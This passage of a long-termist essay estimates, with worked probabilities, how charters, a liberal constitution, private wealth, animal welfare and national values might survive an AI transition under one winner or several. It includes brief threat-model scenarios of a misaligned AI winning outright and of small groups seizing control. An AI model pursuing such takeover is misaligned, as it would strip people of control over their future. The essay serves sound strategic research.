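5. Disappearance of the other party: if the company or state that benefits goes bankrupt, breaks up or is conquered, who inherits its claim? Russia inherited the Soviet Union's seat, but a promise to share profits with a rival may be worthless once the winner has bought the rival. A clause that names a successor the winner can't buy removes that way out.

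## Comparing survival under one winner and under several, with worked cases

Even a well-drafted clause can fail, because its survival depends on several events all turning out favorably. This counts against the idea that present values are most likely to last if the transition has one winner. A single winner may well make its own values permanent, but most of today's values are held by people who would lose.

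### Turning the five questions into a probability

Multiplying the answers to the five questions gives the chance that an arrangement survives through one particular actor:

P(it wins) × P(its controller holds the arrangement) × P(AI carries it faithfully) × P(nothing removes the winner) × P(the winner keeps it).

Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. Suppose the AI company in the running example has a 40% chance of winning. If it wins, there is a 60% chance that its controller believes in the charter, then a 70% chance that the AI carries the charter faithfully, an 80% chance that nothing removes the company, and a 50% chance that it keeps the charter. The chance that all five happen is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 7%.

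The numbers are only illustrations, but none is especially pessimistic. If we learned that the company had won and that its controller believed in the charter, the first two factors would become 1, and the charter's chance of surviving would rise only to 28%. The last two factors also need to be defined over a fixed period, such as a century.

The 7% covers only one route to survival. Another winner might share or tolerate the commitment, or there might be no single winner. The total chance of survival is the chance of each outcome multiplied by the chance of survival in it, added up over all outcomes. One example is a guarantee of religious freedom, which more than one actor might share. In the table, the rival's controller has only a 20% chance of holding the guarantee, and the later factors are the same as before.

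| Outcome | Chance of the outcome | Chance the guarantee survives in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its main supporter wins | 40% | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| A rival wins | 30% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| A misaligned AI wins | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody wins outright | 20% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.4% |

More than half of the total comes from outcomes where the main supporter doesn't win. If that supporter became ten percentage points more likely to win, and the last outcome became ten points less likely, the guarantee's chance of survival would fall to 13.1%. Persuading the rival to care as much as the main supporter would raise it to 17.8%.

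The factors affect one another, so it is a mistake to multiply separate estimates of them. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. In the careful world, the last three factors are 95%, 95% and 90%, and in the reckless one they are 45%, 65% and 10%. The averages are still 70%, 80% and 50%, but the chance of getting all three is now 42% instead of 28%, because the good outcomes tend to occur together. Dependence can also lower the estimate. If the company can win only by skipping tests, the chance that its AI is faithful, given that it won, might be 40%, and the original 7% falls to about 4%. A winner that nobody can remove also has less reason to keep its promises.

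Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two researchers' estimates of how good the future would be if AI doesn't take over. Each researcher multiplies four conditional probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have power, and that society avoids serious errors in reflecting and bargaining. For a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, one researcher gets 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21, and the other gets 0.80 × 0.985 × 0.16 × 0.345, or 0.044.

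They almost agree on the first two factors, and most of the nearly fivefold gap comes from the third. They also warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could change which timeline looks best. Multiplying factors like this is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a number to rely on.

### What one winner changes

Suppose ten companies each hold a tenth of the world's resources, and each one's chance of winning equals its share. If the world stays divided, each company's values govern a tenth of the future. If one company takes everything, each has a 10% chance of its values governing all of it. The expected share is 10% in both cases, but the standard deviation is zero in the divided world and 30 percentage points with a single winner.

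Whether the wider spread of outcomes matters depends on how much of the world an arrangement needs. A minority language needs only a small territory where people still speak it, so a 90% chance of getting nothing is a disaster for it. A ban on a weapon that could kill everyone is nearly useless if it covers only a tenth of the world, so its supporters might reasonably prefer a 10% chance of enforcing it everywhere.

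One winner raises the expected share only if a sole winner is more likely to keep an arrangement than one power among several. A sole winner is harder to remove, but nobody can hold it to its word. Suppose a sole winner has an 80% chance of staying in power, while one power among several has a 50% chance because its neighbours might conquer or outcompete it. Suppose either has a 90% chance of keeping its own convictions, but a promise to outsiders has a 20% chance of being kept under a sole winner and an 80% chance where neighbours can punish a breach.

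| | Sole winner | One power among several |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own conviction | 72% | 45% |
| A promise to outsiders | 16% | 40% |

With these numbers, having one winner makes convictions more likely to survive and promises less likely to. Different numbers could reverse either result, but convictions and promises need separate estimates.

An actor's chance of winning may also differ from its share of resources. In a fast takeoff, a company with 30% of the resources might have an 80% chance of winning, because a small lead can grow quickly. Having one winner instead of several would then raise the expected share held by that company's values from 30% to 80% and cut everyone else's combined share from 70% to 20%.

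### How several powers could last

A world divided among states has not usually kept the same borders for long, because states conquer one another. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes how conquest could stop. International relations scholars use "defence-dominance" to mean that holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it. Castles and trenches favoured defenders for a while, until attackers found ways past them. If defenders still had the advantage once nothing important was left to invent, even weak powers could keep what they had indefinitely.

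Space is the most likely place for this. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why the holder of a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. The distances are enormous, an attacker would struggle to hit specific targets from light-years away, and a defender could surround itself with dust clouds or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The final division of star systems could therefore be close to the first, and would still depend heavily on it even if owners later traded some or gave them away.

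So the rule for making first claims would be very important. If whoever arrives first keeps a system, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins gain a permanent advantage. If governments auction the systems, the richest bidders gain that advantage. A more principled procedure could also go wrong if its designers' principles were mistaken.

These claims could come soon after the takeoff. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

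*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) argues that the easiest time to divide space is before anyone sends the first probes. The parties could each take a region, or they could agree on a single compromise and load it into every probe. If every probe carried the same compromise, nobody would gain by grabbing extra territory. Renegotiating later at a congress at the centre of our supercluster of galaxies would take about 110 million years for each round of talks, and inspectors sent to a distant galaxy might never return. Tomasik's doubts about preserving AI systems' goals also apply to such a compromise.

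Defence-dominance would keep ownership fixed, but a power that nobody can invade could still rewrite its constitution, and no outsider could make it keep its promises to its own people. Defence would also have to be dominant on Earth before settlement starts. If one company or state gains a decisive advantage before then, it can claim all the star systems, and light-years of distance will protect its monopoly.

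Several powers also have to avoid human extinction before they can settle anywhere. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists with bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but make the future 5% less valuable, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. Compared with a divided world without the risk, the expected value of the future is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Staying divided is better in this example, but the world government would be better if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

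### What several powers could trade

When several powers hold different values, they can do better than each ruling its own share. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, racing animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of taking everything. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so each side's expected value is 50.

Instead, the welfarists could offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robots that don't suffer. If the result is worth 60 to each side, both should prefer it to the race. This kind of bargain preserves what each side values most, but it changes both outlooks, and a strict ecologist might not count a forest with robot deer as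 survival.

Someone who thought a mind's value grew with the square of its size would still rather gamble on getting all matter than split it evenly. Half of it would be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. His bargains also give the stronger side more, whether or not that is fair.

Having more powers can make shared projects worthwhile. Suppose each power can spend a unit of resources on a monument worth 1 to itself alone, or on preserving Earth, which is worth 0.05 to every power. Acting alone, each power builds monuments. If ten powers agree to preserve Earth, each gets 0.5 per unit it contributes, which is less than it would get from a monument. If a hundred agree, each gets 5. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats this as a general argument for distributing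 power widely, as long as people still share some goals.

If few possible futures are close to the best achievable, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers partial moral agreement combined with trade the most likely way to reach one. A dictator would have nobody to trade with. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes ways trade can fail. One group may threaten to create whatever another group most hates and then carry out the threat, or a majority may ban the things a minority values most. A sole winner would at least face no threats from rivals, and if it allowed many communities to govern themselves, they could trade under its protection.

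### A liberal constitution

MacAskill's example of the American founders depends first on the United States winning. One of the two Forethought researchers guesses that the United States has an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027. If it does, the researcher guesses a 22% chance that a tiny group takes control through a coup or something similar. Together, these guesses give a 66% chance that the United States wins and no such group takes control. If automation comes only in 2045, the guesses are 35% and 7%, and the combined chance falls to 33%, mainly because China has more time to catch up.

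Both figures exclude the risk of an AI takeover. They are also upper limits, because a country can avoid rule by twenty people and still abandon its constitution. If the remaining steps have the same 28% chance as in the company example, the constitution survives through an American victory about 19% of the time with early automation and about 9% with late automation.

The constitution is easier to teach to an AI than an unwritten tradition because it is a written text with two centuries of interpretation. Millions of officials and soldiers have also sworn to uphold it. It might survive even without an American victory. MacAskill notes that a country could use AI to lock in a constitution within its own borders, and that this could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. A liberal constitution might therefore do about as well among several powers as under one.

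The main argument on the other side is that liberal institutions may have spread because they were useful. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed educated workers, inventive companies and prosperous customers, and it has had to worry about strikes. If AI does the work and the fighting, a government can neglect its citizens without becoming weaker. *Convergence and Compromise* treats this economic explanation as one of several possibilities. Another is that liberal values spread by luck, and that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the trend to continue after AGI.

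Whether the constitution survives also depends on what counts as the constitution. The 1787 text protected the slave trade for twenty years and left most people without a vote. Ideas about elections, rights and divided power have lasted, along with a procedure for amendment. An AI that enforced the original text exactly would have prevented most of what people now admire about the constitution.

### Private wealth

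Many people expect AI to take their jobs but leave their savings intact, and there is a good economic argument for this. Exceptional talent has always been hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX had better people and achieved far more. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough money can run a thousand copies of the best engineer. Talented newcomers without capital then have no way to overtake the rich, and workers lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. Past societies rarely reduced inequality much except through total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, so existing fortunes might become permanent.

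This argument is about what capital could do for its owners, and it doesn't establish that the present owners would keep it. A share in a company is a record that courts and police agree to respect. If AI can easily forge documents, voices and video, and can tamper with the systems that check them, an owner may be unable to prove what she owns or even notice that she has lost it. People relied on trustworthy institutions before photography and might do so again, but small investors would be the easiest to cheat in the meantime. *The future will be weirder than that*, by Michael Dickens, goes further and rejects the idea that machines would do all the work while shareholders kept their rights.

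Suppose an investor owns shares in one AI company with a 40% chance of winning. If it wins, there is a 50% chance that the controller accepts shareholders' claims, a 90% chance that the AI keeps accurate records of them, an 80% chance that nothing removes the company and a 30% chance that it goes on paying. The claim then has about a 4% chance of surviving. Buying shares in every possible winner raises the 40% to nearly 100% if one of them does win, but the claim's chance of surviving rises only to about 11%, because diversification doesn't change the other four probabilities.

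If the surviving claims grew a thousandfold, a diversified $1 million portfolio would have an expected value of about $110 million but an 89% chance of being worth nothing. That risk is a serious problem for someone whose wages no longer cover food.

Private wealth would probably survive better under several powers than under one. Powers that trade need prices, contracts and a way to settle debts, while a single AI that planned the entire economy would need none of these. With several powers, an investor can also move money out of a country that confiscates it. A present fortune is most likely to last a very long time if its owner exchanges it early for something easy to defend, such as a star system bought at auction.

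### Animal welfare

A fast transition could have very different effects on a law that gives hens more space, the practice of factory farming, and the belief that animal suffering matters.

Dickens's case against the survival of the practice rests partly on speed. If AI thinks a hundred times faster than people, five years could bring as much progress as five hundred years of human research. Technology advanced enough to build self-replicating space probes could easily grow meat more cheaply than farms can. He also objects to forecasts in which AI perfects cultivated meat and the farm lobby still gets it banned, since he sees no obvious reason why the politics of 2026 would still matter by then. He finds it more plausible, though still unlikely, that the first superintelligence becomes a world government and takes its values from a written constitution, in which case animals' prospects would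 depend on its provisions on animals.

Hazo, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that if AI serves people, people will still be there with their present tastes, and many of them already find cultivated meat unnatural. Richer consumers might want more meat from real animals. Another commenter, titotal, noted that a person in 1965 would have been astonished that we have powerful computers in our pockets but have never sent anyone beyond the moon. Dickens accepts that the future may be too unpredictable to plan for, but replies that people who expect revolutionary technology and unchanged politics together are making an odd forecast of their own.

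Hazo's objection is a better reason to expect meat to survive than to expect factory farms to. Producers crowd animals because it cuts costs, and people who want natural meat tend to want it from animals raised outdoors. A rich society might therefore keep animal farming but give up its cruellest methods.

Concern for animals has a different weakness, which is that in a bargain weighted by power, animals depend entirely on the people who care about them. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people kill each day can do none of these.

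Suppose each power that might emerge has an independent 20% chance of keeping cruel farms. With one winner, there is a 20% chance that such farms exist anywhere. With ten equal powers, there is an 89% chance that at least one has them, though the expected share of the world that allows them is still 20%. Someone who wants cruelty to end everywhere therefore has a reason to prefer a single winner, although that winner could also allow it everywhere.

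### One nation's moral outlook

Drexel says it is commonly assumed in Washington that the values of whichever country masters AI first will spread without further effort. The usual precedent is Britain, whose language, law and institutions spread with its steam engines. *Convergence and Compromise* gives more direct evidence that power changes other people's morals. British pressure led many countries to abolish the slave trade. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. In 1890, under intense federal pressure, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

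Drexel thinks that even a winner's values will survive in its technology only if someone works to preserve them. American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, with open protocols and no central control, but China turned its part of the network into a powerful system of surveillance and censorship. China already requires its leading AI models to uphold "core socialist values", while in his view the American government has no comparable plan. However, his internet example concerns rivals who remained independent, and a winner with a decisive advantage could prevent others from altering its technology.

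A harder problem for the nation's outlook is that the people who direct its AI may not share its values. The same Forethought researcher put the risk of extreme concentration at 22% after an early American victory and about 50% after a Chinese one. In cases of extreme concentration, the winning outlook belongs to fewer than twenty people, and their country's victory could end the influence of many of their compatriots.

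Winning might also change the winner's outlook. People often moderate unusual moral views because they want to trade with others and avoid conflict, and a nation that dominates the world no longer needs to. Its citizens may also agree less than they seem to. *Convergence and Compromise* compares moral reflection to people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Today nearly everyone in a country can support better health and more wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has both, a citizen who wants endless pleasure and one who wants to satisfy human ambitions would want very different worlds, especially if people can redesign their own minds.

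With several powers rather than one winner, a nation's outlook would be less likely to spread but more likely to keep a territory of its own. Comparison with neighbours might improve the outlook or weaken it, so people who want it preserved exactly might see such comparison as a danger.

### What two published estimates can support

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, so the variance is 2,500. A fall of a third would leave about 1,667, which is the variance after news that moves the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%. So he expects that a well-informed observer will learn a good deal from this century's events about how the future will go, but that most of the uncertainty will remain.

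He reaches the figure by judgment, not calculation. He supports it with the mechanisms that might make outcomes permanent and with forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, which gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. The estimate is a reason to take this century's decisions seriously. It is little evidence about whether today's charters and laws will last, because a permanent reset would also reduce the variance. It also doesn't favour one winner over several, because a frozen division of space would reduce the variance too.

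Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) discusses how much difference effort can make when we don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose an outsider gives a city council a 50% chance of passing a bill. If the members are undecided, lobbying them may help. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision the outsider doesn't know, lobbying them is probably useless.

In the model, each unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount, α. If the true chance of success is p, the effort raises it by about α × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and close to zero near either extreme. When we are unsure of p, the expected gain is

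α × [m(1 − m) − Var(p)],

where m is our average estimate of p. If we know that p is 50%, the bracket equals 0.25. If p is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average is still 50% but the bracket is only 0.0475, so the same effort achieves about a fifth as much.

Forethought applies this to the chance that humanity, if it survives, reaches a mostly great future. Under the essay's best-guess distribution, which puts most of the weight near zero, uncertainty about the true chance cuts the expected benefit of effort by about 60%. The reduction is smaller for work on survival, because we know more about how likely survival is. Accounting for uncertainty therefore makes survival work look about twice as good relative to work on improving the future.

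The essay presents these results as tentative. They depend on a subjective distribution, on very broad categories and on the assumption that the same effort shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether a problem is easy or nearly hopeless. They don't give the probability that any particular arrangement will survive. But the method is useful for thinking about the company's charter. Its 28% chance of survival might mean that the outcome is still undecided and better drafting could help. It might also mean that there is a 28% chance that survival is already certain and a 72% chance that it is impossible, in which case better drafting would make no difference.

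The essay also suggests that when several factors multiply, someone working on one should act as if the others will turn out well. Suppose a drafter can raise the chance that the winner keeps the charter from 50% to 60%. That adds 1.3 percentage points to the original 7%, but 5.6 points if the company has won and its controller believes in the charter. Almost all of the benefit comes in cases where the AI is also faithful and the company stays in power. The drafter should therefore prefer a clause that works very well with a faithful AI to one that is mediocre with any AI.
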